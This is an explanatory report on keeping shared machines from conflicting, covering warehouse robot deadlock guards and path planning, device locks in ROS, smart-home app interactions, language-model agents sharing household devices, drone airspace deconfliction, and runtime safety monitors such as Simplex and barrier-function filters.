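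In OpenRing, each stretch of aisle between crossings has room for a queue of at least two vehicles. Vehicles deadlock when full stretches form a ring and the vehicle at the head of each queue needs to enter the next stretch. With two places in each stretch, eight vehicles can deadlock around a single block, even if the rest of the floor is empty. Before a vehicle takes the last place in a stretch, a guard program checks where the vehicle at the head of that queue is going. If that next stretch is also full, the guard checks the head of the queue there, and so on. It lets the vehicle enter if this chain reaches a free place or an exit, and refuses if the chain leads back to where it started. The guard only has to follow one chain of queues, so it never has to list the joint states of the floor.

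Lin and colleagues tested the guard with three existing route-planning programs on eight floor layouts. When vehicles had to keep strictly to the planned order at each crossing, 80 of 126 runs deadlocked. When the planners ran inside OpenRing, none did. The guard is not the only reason for the improvement, because OpenRing also lets a planned order expire after a limited time. The time limit matters because vehicles can get stuck waiting for their turn even when every aisle has room. All the tests were simulations, though some modelled the physics of a commercial vehicle and one had as many as 1,108 vehicles on the floor at once.

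The guarantee limits throughput. Lin and colleagues prove that if vehicles may stop at any time and must never wait inside a crossing, no rule can move them through a stretch at a higher rate than its number of places divided by the time it takes to drive along it. For example, a stretch with two places and a driving time of ten seconds can carry at most one vehicle every five seconds. Their method also needs room for two vehicles in each stretch, so it doesn't directly cover floors divided into the one-vehicle zones that some commercial fleet managers use.

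### Locks on devices

A robot arm that several programs can command is much like the corridor. Claiming the arm corresponds to entering the corridor, and releasing it corresponds to leaving. While one program holds the arm, the supervisor should disable claims by the others, an arrangement programmers call a lock.

The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of open-source robot software, has such a lock in its ros2_control package. The package's documentation page *Class ResourceManager* distinguishes command interfaces, which a program uses to move a joint, from state interfaces, which it uses to read the joint's position or speed. Only one program can claim a command interface at a time, and the claim ends automatically when the part of the program holding it finishes. Any number of programs can read a state interface, since reading doesn't move the joint.

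However, each lock covers only one interface, and a joint can have several. Sample output from ROS-Industrial, a project that adapts ROS for industry, lists separate position, velocity and acceleration commands for each joint of a demonstration robot, with velocity claimed and the other two free. If a second program claimed position, both claims would be exclusive, but the two programs could still send conflicting commands to the same motor. The software asks the hardware's driver to approve each new combination of claims, but ROS drivers are meant to accept by default. Whoever writes a robot's driver therefore has to add a check that rejects conflicting claims on the same joint.

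A lock can also block a program that should have access. ros2_control lets engineers name a fallback controller to take over when the main one fails. According to ROS's *Controller Manager*, the fallback can start only if the interfaces it needs are available at that moment, and the page recommends testing the arrangement in simulation first. If an unrelated program holds one of those interfaces, a correctly working lock will prevent the fallback from starting.

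Two programs that need the same two devices can deadlock just as the two robots did, if one holds the arm and waits for the camera while the other holds the camera and waits for the arm. The usual solution is to make every program claim devices in the same order, say arm before camera, so that programs can't end up waiting for each other in a loop. This wastes a little capacity, because a program may have to claim the arm well before using it. The robots could likewise always reserve zone 1 before zone 2, whichever they drive through first.

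Priority rules handle urgent cases. For example, an emergency-stop program should be able to take control of a robot arm from a packing program at any time. But a program with low priority may never get its turn, and taking a device away halfway through a task can be dangerous. If the arm is holding a box over a conveyor belt, it has to put the box down before doing anything else.

Another common addition is an expiry time. Without one, a program that crashes while holding a lock could keep the device out of use until someone intervened. If the lock lasts 30 seconds unless the program renews it, the device becomes free at most 30 seconds after the crash. But the program may only have been slow, and it may send its command after 40 seconds, when another program already holds the lock. The device, or a small program in front of it, therefore needs to check that each command comes from the current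 holder.

### When household programs interact

Smart homes have the same problem with many more programs, and nobody designs the combination. Software engineers use the term "feature interaction" when functions that work properly alone interfere with each other once installed together. The term comes from telephone networks, where call waiting and call forwarding could both respond to the same busy line.

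*IOTGUARD* (Celik, Tan and McDaniel, 2019) describes how three apps can together unlock the door of an empty house. The first, installed to deter burglars, switches the lights on and off to make the house look occupied. The second puts the house into "home" mode when the living-room light comes on. The third responds to "home" mode by turning on the heater and unlocking the patio door.

The apps in that story form a chain in which one app's action triggers the next. Apps can also send opposite commands to one device in response to different events. In an example from Celik and colleagues, a fire app opens the water valve to supply the sprinklers, and a leak app closes the valve when it detects water on the floor. Two apps can also respond to the same event in opposite ways, for example if one switches a light on when somebody moves and another switches it off.

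Their system, IoTGuard, was an early attempt to supervise all of this while the apps run. It rewrites each app so that a server must approve each action before the app takes it. When something happens in the house, the app sends the server a description of the event and the action it is about to take. The server adds both to a graph of everything the apps have done, which shows how one app's action can trigger another. It checks the graph against 36 policies, such as "the door must always be locked when the user is not home". If the action would break a policy, the server rejects it and the app skips it. The server closely resembles Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor because it only disables actions. But IoTGuard's policies mostly concern safety, and it has no general test for whether the apps can still do their jobs.

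Celik and colleagues tested IoTGuard on 20 apps that they had built with deliberate flaws, and it caught all 12 policy violations. They then ran 65 real apps in a simulated house with 29 devices, where IoTGuard enforced 11 policies. Some of the apps were for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform, and the rest were rules from IFTTT, a service that links devices to websites and other software. Celik and colleagues report 16 blocked actions or states in the abstract, but 18 in the evaluation for the shared-device test alone. IoTGuard's check added about 90 milliseconds to a typical response time of half a second, and 122 milliseconds when ten apps interacted.

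These results show that ordinary apps can interfere with each other, but not how often they do in real homes. The researchers deliberately gave apps access to many of the same devices, for instance by connecting an app that turns "things" off to every switch in the house. Apps in a typical household would probably share fewer devices.

The sprinkler case also shows a limit of the approach. Both commands serve safety, so a rule that puts safety first doesn't resolve the conflict. IoTGuard relies on the owner to decide in advance which command should win. If the owner hasn't, it either applies the first matching policy or sends a prompt, which is of little use if the owner is asleep. Celik and colleagues acknowledge that blocking can also do harm, as when a policy that keeps the door locked during a holiday keeps out the security firm the owner asked to check the house.

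### AI agents that share devices

Researchers have also used language models to control household devices, and recent designs often use several agents with separate roles. An agent may choose a different action each time, so nobody can list its possible commands in advance, which Celik and colleagues could do for a fixed app. Most of the new designs therefore keep a conventional check between the agents and the devices.

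*HearthNet* (Haddadi, 2026) runs a small set of agents on a hub in the home. An agent needs a lease, the temporary claim described above, before it can operate a device, and the system rejects outdated or unauthorised commands before they reach the device. Leases are useful here because a language model can take several seconds to answer, and the house may have changed in the meantime. Haddadi demonstrated on working equipment that the system could reject such commands and resolve a conflict between agents. The demonstration shows that the mechanism can work but gives little evidence of how often it would fail over months of use.

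*S5-SHB Agent* (2026) settles conflicts with a series of rules. If two agents send different commands to the same device and one of them is the designated safety agent, that agent wins, and no other component can overrule it. Otherwise a language model considers the situation and the residents' preferences and picks a winner. If the model fails to produce an answer, the system scores each agent with the formula

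*S* = 0.6 × *a* × (1 − 0.5*c*) + 0.4*π*,

where *a* is the share of the agent's past commands that the system accepted, *c* is its rate of past conflicts and *π* is its fixed priority. A fixed priority order is the last resort. To see how the formula works, take an agent with 90 per cent acceptance, 20 per cent conflicts and a priority of 0.5. It scores 0.686. An agent with a higher priority of 0.8 but only 60 per cent acceptance and 40 per cent conflicts scores 0.608 and loses.

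As a side effect, the formula lowers an agent's score for having been in conflicts, whether or not the agent was right. A leak detector that often has to contradict a poorly designed irrigation program would lose points for working correctly, unless its commands went through the safety agent. If both the sprinkler and the leak valve belonged to the safety agent, the unconditional rule would not decide between them, and the conflict would remain inside that agent.

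It may be better to find such conflicts before they happen. *SHACR* (2026) searches a home's automation rules for pairs that contradict each other and uses a language model to explain each conflict in plain language and propose a repair. The model may change a trigger, a condition or an action, but it may not delete rules or devices. The system applies a repair only after somebody approves it, and then checks the result. This design uses the model to explain rules to non-programmers, which it does well, and limits the damage from a bad suggestion. But it depends on the owner reading the explanation before approving a repair.

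Owners of industrial equipment may also be unwilling to reveal their programs' goals. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) deals with language-model agents that share parts of an electric power grid. It objects that many classical methods assume a single coordinator that knows the state of the whole system and every agent's goals, and it proposes that the agents resolve conflicts while keeping some of that information confidential. The objection is fair where goals are concerned, but it applies less to a simple lock. A supervisor that grants exclusive use of a battery needs to know which agent holds it and which agents are requesting it, but not why they want it.

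### Why a lock doesn't settle heating and cooling

A lock ensures that only one program commands a device at a time, but not that the programs' effects are compatible. Suppose a heating program holds the lock on a room's heater and a cooling program holds the lock on its air conditioner. Both locks work, since neither program commands the other's device. But both devices change the room's temperature, which no program has locked, so one program can undo the other's effect.

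One of IoTGuard's policies is that the heater and the air conditioner must not be on at the same time. In the simulated house, two apps broke this rule when they had the same temperature setting, and IoTGuard blocked the air conditioner. This prevents the most obvious waste, but the apps can still work against each other by running the heater and the air conditioner alternately.

Suppose the heating program aims for at least 22°C and the cooling program for at most 20°C. The room is at 21°C and the heater starts first. It warms the room to 22°C and switches off. The air conditioner can then start, so it cools the room to 20°C and switches off, and the heater starts again. This cycle is a livelock, and it wastes electricity until someone notices. A supervisor that checks one command at a time would allow all of them, because the two devices are never on together and each command is reasonable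 given the temperature at that moment.

Whether the non-blocking test would detect the problem depends on which states the engineer marks as finished. If "both devices off" counts, the system passes because it reaches that state twice in every cycle. If the engineer instead marks the temperatures that satisfy both programs, the system fails because no temperature is both at least 22°C and at most 20°C. Even if a system passes, its machines may never finish, because the test shows only that they can. Ramadge and Wonham's survey describes an extension of the theory to endless sequences of events, partly to deal with livelock.

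The supervisor also needs information on whether the two devices affect each other, which a list of commands doesn't provide. Ding, Hu and Cheng designed IoTSafe to capture physical interactions between devices and enforce policies on them. It could, for example, treat a heater and a window opener as connected even if their programs exchange no messages.

The conflict is fairly simple to fix once somebody has identified the shared quantity. A single program can treat the room's temperature as the shared resource and control it using both the heater and the air conditioner. Alternatively, the two devices can have targets with a gap between them. If the heater runs only below 19°C and the air conditioner only above 24°C, both stay off at temperatures in between.

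## How do warehouses and drone operators keep their machines apart?

Warehouses usually plan a timed path for each robot and check the paths against each other, because the lists of joint states used in supervisory control theory would be impossibly long for a thousand robots. On one of Amazon's storage floors, a job might start when a customer orders a book. A central program picks a robot, which drives under the shelving unit that holds the book, lifts the unit and carries it to a workstation, where somebody takes the book out. The robot then carries the unit back to a storage space. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, models the floor as a network of locations where a robot can drive forward, turn, load, unload or wait.

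*Late Autumn* (2026) lists other warehouse systems, in which robots climb racks, run on a grid above stacked bins, or work beside human pickers. In all of them, software has to keep assigning jobs and planning paths so that the robots don't collide.

Computer scientists call the planning problem multi-agent path finding. In its simplest form, the floor is a grid and time passes in equal steps. In each step, a robot either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. *AI Buzzwords Explained* (2017) compares this to a sliding puzzle with eight tiles in a nine-space frame. Storage takes up most of a warehouse floor, leaving corridors too narrow for two loaded robots to pass.

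Planners look mainly for two kinds of conflict. In a vertex conflict, two robots are due in the same cell at the same time. In a swap conflict, two robots in neighbouring cells are due to change places in a single step, so they would meet head-on without sharing a cell. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019), which collects the standard definitions, also describes a following conflict, in which one robot enters a cell that another occupied one step earlier. Many planners allow following, since banning it forces robots to leave gaps between them.

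### Two robots and one gap

Suppose two parallel aisles, upper and lower, are each four cells long. Shelving separates them except for a gap between their second cells, U2 and L2. Robot A must get from U3 to L4, and robot B from L1 to U1, so both must use the gap, in opposite directions. An example in *Routing and Scheduling in Answer Set Programming applied to Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2024) has the same starts, goals and paths, but its grid has no shelving.

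Sharon, Stern and colleagues introduced conflict-based search for such problems in 2012, in *Conflict-Based Search For Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding*. The method first plans a path for each robot as if it were alone. A's shortest path takes four steps and B's takes three, a total of seven. The search then compares the paths and finds a swap conflict. At time 1, A is at U2 and B is at L2, and each is due to move into the other's cell.

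At least one robot has to give up that move, so the search splits into two branches. One forbids A from moving from U2 to L2 in that step, and the other forbids B from moving from L2 to U2. Each constraint applies to one robot at one moment, and only that robot gets a new path. In the branch that constrains B, B's best response is to wait one step, which raises the total to eight. But A and B are then both at L2 at time 2, which is a vertex conflict, so the search splits again. In the branch that also bans B from L2 at time 2, B waits at L1 for two steps and enters L2 at time 3, as A moves on to L3. No vertex or swap conflict remains, and the total is nine.

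| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in every plan below | U3 | U2 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L4 | L4 |
| B, planned alone | L1 | L2 | U2 | U1 | U1 | U1 | U1 |
| B, after the search | L1 | L1 | L1 | L2 | U2 | U1 | U1 |
| B, with a spare step | L1 | L1 | L1 | L1 | L2 | U2 | U1 |

The search always continues from the plan with the fewest total steps, so the first conflict-free plan it finds has the lowest possible total. Here, sending B through the gap first ties with sending A first, because B takes three steps and A takes six, which also makes nine. If the last robot needs to arrive as early as possible, A should go first, because both robots then reach their goals by time 5 instead of time 6.

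The method's main advantage is that it plans for one robot at a time. *Conflict-based Search for Optimal Multi-agent Pathfinding*, the later journal version, contrasts this with methods that treat all the robots as a single agent. The main disadvantage is that every conflict can double the number of branches, so twenty conflicts could produce about a million in the worst case. The method tends to do well in layouts with corridors and bottlenecks, and badly in large open spaces, where robots have many equally short paths to try.

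### When a robot runs late

The nine-step plan works only if both robots stay on schedule. B is due to enter L2 in the same step that A leaves, so if A is one step late, B drives into A. Real robots are often late. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) attributes this to limits on acceleration and turning, delayed messages and variation in the robots' controllers.

The planner could add slack by making B wait one more step, as in the last row of the table. A can then be one step late without a collision. *CREST* (2026), a paper on rearranging warehouse shelves, calls a plan with this property 1-robust. But if A is two steps late, B still hits it, and the extra wait delays B even when every robot is on time.

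Deployed systems more often preserve the order in which robots pass and ignore the planned times. They turn the plan into an action dependency graph, which *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) explains. Each dot in the graph is one action by one robot, and each arrow means that one action must finish before another may start. Some arrows link the actions of a single robot, since A has to arrive at U2 before it can leave. Others link different robots, so B may start moving into L2 only after A has finished moving out. The robots report each completed action, and the system lets an action start once all the actions it depends on are complete.

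If A now stops at L2 for a minute, B waits at L1 for a minute. The method is safe however long the delay lasts, as long as it ends and the original plan had no conflicts. The arrows must also not form a loop, because the machines would then deadlock. *CREST* shows that a 1-robust plan never produces such a loop.

If A breaks down at L2, B waits until somebody removes A or the fleet manager makes a new plan. The fixed order can waste time even when nothing is broken. If A is held up at U3, before the gap, B could go through the empty gap, but the graph still puts A first. *A Feedback Scheme to Reorder a Multi-Agent Execution Schedule* (2020) describes a version that can reverse the arrows between robots, so that B goes first if A is late enough. It has to reject any reversal that would create a loop in the graph.

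### Thousands of robots at once

Amazon announced its millionth robot in June 2025, in a network of more than 300 sites. Most of its robots move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that pick up products or packages, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网. The arms can add to the traffic by causing extra trips for the shelving units. This happened in early 2025, when Amazon's Vulcan arm had to pass about 19 per cent of requests to people because it could not plan how to pick the item.

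Robots on a warehouse floor get new jobs all day, so the planner has to run continuously. *DeepFleet* notes that conflict-based search and several faster methods work well with abstract robots but are hard to scale when the model includes how real robots move.

A common shortcut is prioritised planning, in which a planner chooses a path for one robot at a time, avoiding the paths already chosen. This is fast, but the result depends heavily on the order. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, trained a neural network to choose the order and left the paths to a conventional planner. The team came from MIT and Symbotic, a warehouse automation company that also funded the work. In simulated warehouses, the method delivered about 25 per cent more packages per robot than the alternatives, according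 to MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*. The method is still far from deployment. According to MIT News, companies would want it because a jam or a collision can force them to close a whole warehouse for hours while people sort it out.

Changing the traffic rules can also make planning easier. *TRACS* (2026) makes aisles one-way, in alternating directions. Its planner succeeded in every simulated run with 100, 500 and 1,000 robots, while the success rate of its closest competitor on planning speed fell from 85 to 67 per cent as the fleet grew. The robots queue more often, but short local queues take little computation to manage.

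Amazon is trying to forecast congestion with its DeepFleet models, which learn from records of how robots moved on real floors. Amazon says it can't simulate the floor instead, because simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time takes too much computing power, and the fleet already uses all the available computing time to improve its plans.

The *DeepFleet* paper tested four models on seven floors that it had kept out of the training data, and had each model predict the next 60 seconds. The model with the best overall results misplaced robots by an average of 8.7 metres, even after the test allowed for differences in timing. It did much better on congestion, with an error of 3.4 per cent. The paper defines congestion delay as

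(*t*ₜₒₜₐₗ − *t*_free) / *t*ₜₒₜₐₗ,

where *t*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the actual travel time and *t*_free is the time the same trips would take if robots could pass through each other. If robots really lose 20 per cent of their time to each other, an error of 3.4 per cent means a forecast of about 19.3 or 20.7 per cent.

A model whose forecasts are off by 8.7 metres can't prevent collisions, so another system has to keep the robots apart. But a good congestion forecast can help decide which robot should get which job. Amazon says DeepFleet improves the fleet's travel time by 10 per cent. The paper tests forecasts, not travel times, so the only support for that figure is Amazon's own statement.

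### Fleets from several makers

Amazon builds its own robots, but many factories buy from several makers, whose machines use different message formats. VDA 5050, an interface published by the German car industry association, lets one fleet manager command vehicles of different makes. The fleet manager sends a vehicle an order listing points and the stretches between them, but releases only the first part. The vehicle may not drive past the last released point. It reports its position, the last point it passed, its battery charge, its load and any errors.

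Partial release fits a dependency graph well. In the two-aisle example, the fleet manager would hold B at L1 and release L2 once A had reported leaving it. But VDA 5050 standardises only the messages. The fleet manager's software determines which vehicle has priority, so in practice whoever configures that software makes the decision. The interface also has no channel between fleet managers, so two fleet managers with vehicles in the same aisle can't use it to coordinate them.

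Open-RMF, an open-source system with roots in Singapore's hospitals, was designed for buildings with several fleet managers. Each robot maker keeps its own fleet manager, and a program called an adapter posts its robots' planned routes and times to a shared schedule. If two routes conflict, the adapters propose routes that make room for each other, and by default Open-RMF selects the combination that finishes soonest. It also passes on requests for doors and lifts, so that a cleaning robot and a medicine cart don't both try to use the same lift.

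How well this works depends on how much control each maker allows. Some fleets accept new routes, some accept only commands to pause and resume, and some only report where their robots are. If two fleets only report positions, Open-RMF can detect a conflict between them but can't resolve it.

People, manual forklifts and unconnected robots remain outside both systems. If a forklift driver enters a stretch of floor that the fleet manager has reserved for a robot, the robot's own sensors have to stop it, and the dependency graph handles the stop like any other delay. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025) describes a Volvo Group site where six robots carry mufflers to an assembly line, up to 130 times a day, along a 150-metre route that they share with pedestrians and manually driven vehicles. Ceiling cameras locate the robots and map the occupied floor.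 A central computer can't direct the pedestrians, so it plans the robots' movements around whatever is there. The robots are cheap because they need few sensors, but they depend on the cameras and the Wi-Fi.

### Reserving airspace

Delivery drones have more room than warehouse robots, but competing companies fly them over the same suburbs and no single fleet manager controls them all. The companies rely on strategic deconfliction, which removes conflicts between planned flights before take-off. ASTM International's F3548 standard sets out how their software does this.

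If a family near Dallas orders a pizza by drone, the delivery company's software plans a route and encloses it in volumes of airspace, each with boundaries on the map, a lowest and highest altitude, and a start and end time. The company submits this plan through an uncrewed aircraft system (UAS) service supplier, which exchanges flight plans with other suppliers. The supplier looks up which of them have plans in the area, fetches the details and compares them with the new plan.

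Two plans conflict only if they overlap in area, altitude and time. If the pizza drone needs a volume from 12:00 to 12:03 and a competitor has reserved it from 12:02 to 12:05, they conflict for one minute. The pizza company can leave a minute earlier, fly at a different altitude or go around. In the process outlined by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the supplier detects the conflict and the operator adjusts its flight. Normally the later plan has to change, but a higher-priority flight, such as an emergency flight, can displace an earlier plan, whose operator must then replan. NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* explains that operators can sometimes negotiate to share an overlap without replanning.

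Two suppliers might check the same empty airspace at the same moment and both reserve it. The standard guards against this by requiring each supplier to show that it has the current version of every relevant plan. If another plan was registered first, the shared directory rejects the new plan, and the supplier has to fetch the other one and check again.

Large reservations waste airspace. If a ten-minute flight reserves its whole route as one volume, it blocks the route for ten minutes. Reserving ten equal sections for two minutes each would use a fifth as much airspace, measured as volume multiplied by time. But a drone is more likely to miss a short reservation, such as when a headwind slows it. CNA, a US research organisation, tested this kind of segmentation in live flights, along with different priority rules.

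### Shared airspace around Dallas

The FAA and six industry suppliers tested parts of the standard between July 2022 and April 2023, according to the FAA's *UFT Final Report*. CANSO's *Wing Simulating Sharing the Dallas Skies* describes a project by seven drone operators, including Amazon's Prime Air, UPS and Zipline, to introduce strategic conflict detection around Dallas, starting with simulations. The FAA has since authorised flights there beyond the pilot's line of sight, below 400 feet and away from crewed aircraft. Wing (2025), the drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that the first operational flights in US airspace shared this way took place in June 2024. By May 2025, Wing and Flytrex were making daily deliveries in overlapping airspace.

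Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace in January and February 2026 with no airspace conflicts, according to a Flytrex press release carried in sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026). They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In the suburb of Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) also attributes the results to Flytrex, and neither account cites an independent count.

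The lack of conflicts mainly shows that the software did what it was built to do, which is to keep overlapping plans from going ahead. Flytrex doesn't report how many plans had to change, which would show how much interference the system prevented, or how close the drones came to each other in flight. Even if every flight were an independent test, zero conflicts in 8,000 flights would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,700, by the usual 95 per cent bound of three divided by the number of flights.

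The figure in the press release's headline, nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month with other operators, is hard to reconcile with 8,000 in two months. Rapid growth may explain some of the difference, since combined daily flights more than tripled from January to February. Still, two competitors have run a daily service in shared airspace without having to coordinate by hand, and the robotaxi companies in Austin appear to have nothing similar.

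### When a drone leaves its volume

A reservation protects other aircraft only while the drone stays inside it. If the drone strays, its supplier marks the flight as nonconforming and alerts the suppliers of other flights that might be affected. The flight can return to normal if the drone gets back inside its volumes or the operator arranges a new plan. If neither is possible, the flight becomes contingent, and the supplier publishes new volumes for where the drone might go, even if they overlap other companies' reservations. The standard doesn't let one company's supplier steer another company's aircraft, so the other operators then decide whether to delay, reroute or land their drones.

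Human pilots are a further safeguard. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a Flytrex pilot who watches up to ten drones at once. The pilot doesn't normally fly them but is trained to take over, and once brought a drone back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off.

Aircraft that never file a plan leave a bigger gap. *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*, from the Airbus innovation centre Acubed, found that the safety benefit grew with participation as long as drones mostly kept to their plans. It did not study the effects of weather. Participation matters because the system can separate two flights in advance only if it knows about both. If 80 per cent of flights take part and flights meet at random, the system covers 64 per cent of encounters (0.8 × 0.8). At 50 per cent participation,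 it covers 25 per cent.

Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree about how much to settle before take-off (strategic deconfliction) and how much to resolve during the flight (dynamic deconfliction). NASA's concept treats strategic deconfliction as only the first layer of protection, so later layers have to deal with a drone that is already off course.

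## How can a monitor correct unsafe actions while machines are moving?

A drone that has drifted out of its reserved airspace may be only seconds from another drone, which leaves no time to negotiate a new flight plan. A monitor has to check what the machines are about to do and change it if necessary, early enough to leave them room to stop. The three main methods differ in how much of a machine's own command they keep. A Simplex system switches the machine to a simpler program, a barrier-function filter adjusts the command slightly, and a shield replaces the command only if it would lead to a broken rule.

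### The last moment to brake

Suppose two warehouse robots are driving straight at each other with a closing speed of 4 m/s, and their centres must stay at least 1 metre apart. Each can brake at 2 m/s², so together they can reduce the closing speed at 4 m/s². Stopping uses up 4² ÷ (2 × 4) = 2 metres of the distance between them, so they have to start braking while their centres are at least 3 metres apart.

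Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, turned this calculation into a barrier function, a number that depends on the machines' positions and speeds and must stay at or above zero. For two robots meeting head-on it is

*h* = √(2*a*(*g* − *D*)) − *c*,

where *g* is the gap between their centres, *D* is the required separation, *a* is their combined braking and *c* is their closing speed. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the robots could still stop in time, so *h* is the speed they have to spare. In the example, *h* = √(2 × 4 × (*g* − 1)) − 4, which is zero at a gap of 3 metres and positive at any larger gap. If the robots aren't meeting head-on, *c* includes only the part of their relative velocity that points along the line between them.

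The 3-metre figure assumes that both robots brake fully and at once. If one of them keeps a constant speed, the combined braking halves and the gap has to be 5 metres. A half-second delay in sensing or computing adds another 2 metres, because the robots are still closing at 4 m/s. If the second robot speeds up as hard as the first one brakes, the closing speed doesn't fall. These methods therefore rest on the basic assumption that nearby machines follow the monitor's commands. That assumption is difficult for a roadside supervisor of mixed traffic, since human drivers can ignore its commands.

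### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which control engineers introduced in the 1990s, combines two controllers. The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe, perhaps because it is a neural network. The baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to prove safe. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller when it detects danger, and in later versions switches back once the danger has passed.

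The hard part is deciding when to switch. At a gap of 2.9 metres, the two robots in the example are still well apart but can no longer stop in time, so checking whether their next position is safe isn't enough. The module has to switch while the baseline controller can still recover. If it checks ten times a second, the robots get 0.4 metres closer between checks, so it has to switch at any gap below 3.4 metres.

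In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) built Simplex modules for teams of robots and tested them in simulation. In one test, two delivery robots drove around a small grid while a decision module checked the next few points on each robot's route. If both were heading for the same place, the safe controller made one wait until the other had finished. The module also monitored the edge of the grid and the robots' batteries. Several alarms could go off together, so the researchers ranked them by hand, with collisions first and batteries last. That order is sensible, but if one robot broke down at a shared destination, the other might keep waiting until its battery ran out.

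Proving a baseline controller safe is much harder for a large group than for one machine. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, remove the need for that proof by checking each plan before the machines follow it. At every step, the advanced controller proposes the next command for all the machines. The baseline controller extends it into a plan that should end in a state that stays safe, such as every robot standing still. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it and sends the machines its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machines carry out the next command from the last plan that passed.

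The safety proof assumes that the machines start with a plan that is safe forever, which is easy to provide if they are parked. After they carry out one command from a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. The module replaces a stored plan only with another one that it has checked, so a safe plan is always available, however bad the two controllers are. The proof also requires an accurate model of how the machines move and a limit on outside disturbances. Cars can stay safe forever by pulling over and stopping, but fixed-wing aircraft might have to fly in separate circles until somebody intervenes.

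A decision module could stay safe by rejecting every new plan, so Sheikhi and colleagues also prove a result they call transparency. The advanced controller stays in charge at every step if it never gives a command from which the machines couldn't recover and the other two parts work as well as possible.

They tested the design on simulated robots that start around a circle and have to cross to the opposite side. With seven robots, the baseline controller once produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The module rejected it and used the stored plan to keep the robots apart. In a run with 12 robots, the module rejected ten plans, but every robot still reached its goal. No two robots came closer than 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

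That run was not typical. When Sheikhi and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times for each group size, only 8 per cent of the robots in groups of 12 finished, and none did in larger groups. A conflict between two robots switched the entire group to the stored plan, which sent them all out of the circle. The advanced controller then brought them back in, another conflict arose, and the cycle repeated, much like a livelock.

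Command blending switches only some of the robots to the stored plan. The module switches one robot from a conflicting pair to its part of the stored plan, leaves the others on the new plan, and checks the combination. If the combination fails, the module switches another robot and checks again. In the worst case, every robot ends up on the stored plan, which has already passed the check. The extra checks take time, but far more robots reach their goals.

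| Robots in the circle | Reached goal, all switched together | Reached goal, with blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

Even with blending, about two fifths of the robots in the largest group didn't finish, although the safety proof covers them too.

The second case study used simulated F-16 fighters crossing a circle at about 800 feet per second. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that engineers have mostly analysed with two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks let two pass 175 feet apart, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near mid-air collision. Black-Box Simplex, set to keep them 1,500 feet apart, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the minimum was 1,500.5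 feet, and the aircraft ended up flying in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. Black-Box Simplex can also interfere less than the neural networks alone. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks kept the closest pair 5,342 feet apart, which meant much longer detours.

Computing time could be a problem at this scale. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. Simulating 15 aircraft one after another at that rate covers only about seven seconds of flight per decision. An avoidance manoeuvre, plus the several seconds of steady separation that the check requires, will often last longer, so a real system would need faster or parallel computing. Slow robots are easier. For seven of them, the module needed only about two milliseconds to compute every position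 they might reach despite small disturbances. (Researchers have also applied such reachability checks to plans from language models.)

### Changing each command as little as possible

Switching controllers discards the advanced controller's command even if it was nearly right. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt instead use the barrier function as a filter. Let *û*ᵢ be the acceleration that robot *i*'s own controller commands and *u*ᵢ the acceleration that the robot actually carries out. The filter chooses the accelerations that minimise

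Σᵢ ‖*u*ᵢ − *û*ᵢ‖²

while keeping every robot within its acceleration limit and satisfying, for every pair of robots,

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*³.

The second condition limits how fast *h* may fall. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly, so the robots can do almost anything. As *h* approaches zero the limit tightens, and at zero *h* may not fall at all. If the robots start with *h* at or above zero for every pair and always obey the condition, *h* can never become negative. The constant *γ* sets how late the filter intervenes. With *γ* = 1, the head-on example gives these results for two robots whose controllers command a steady speed:

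| Gap between centres | *h* at 4 m/s | Combined braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.66 | None |
| 4 m | 0.90 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3 m | 0 | 4 m/s² (the maximum) |
| 2 m | −1.17 | More than the robots have |

The filter starts to brake the robots when they are about 4.7 metres apart, gently at first, so they would already have slowed by the time they reached 3 metres. The calculation is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve many times a second.

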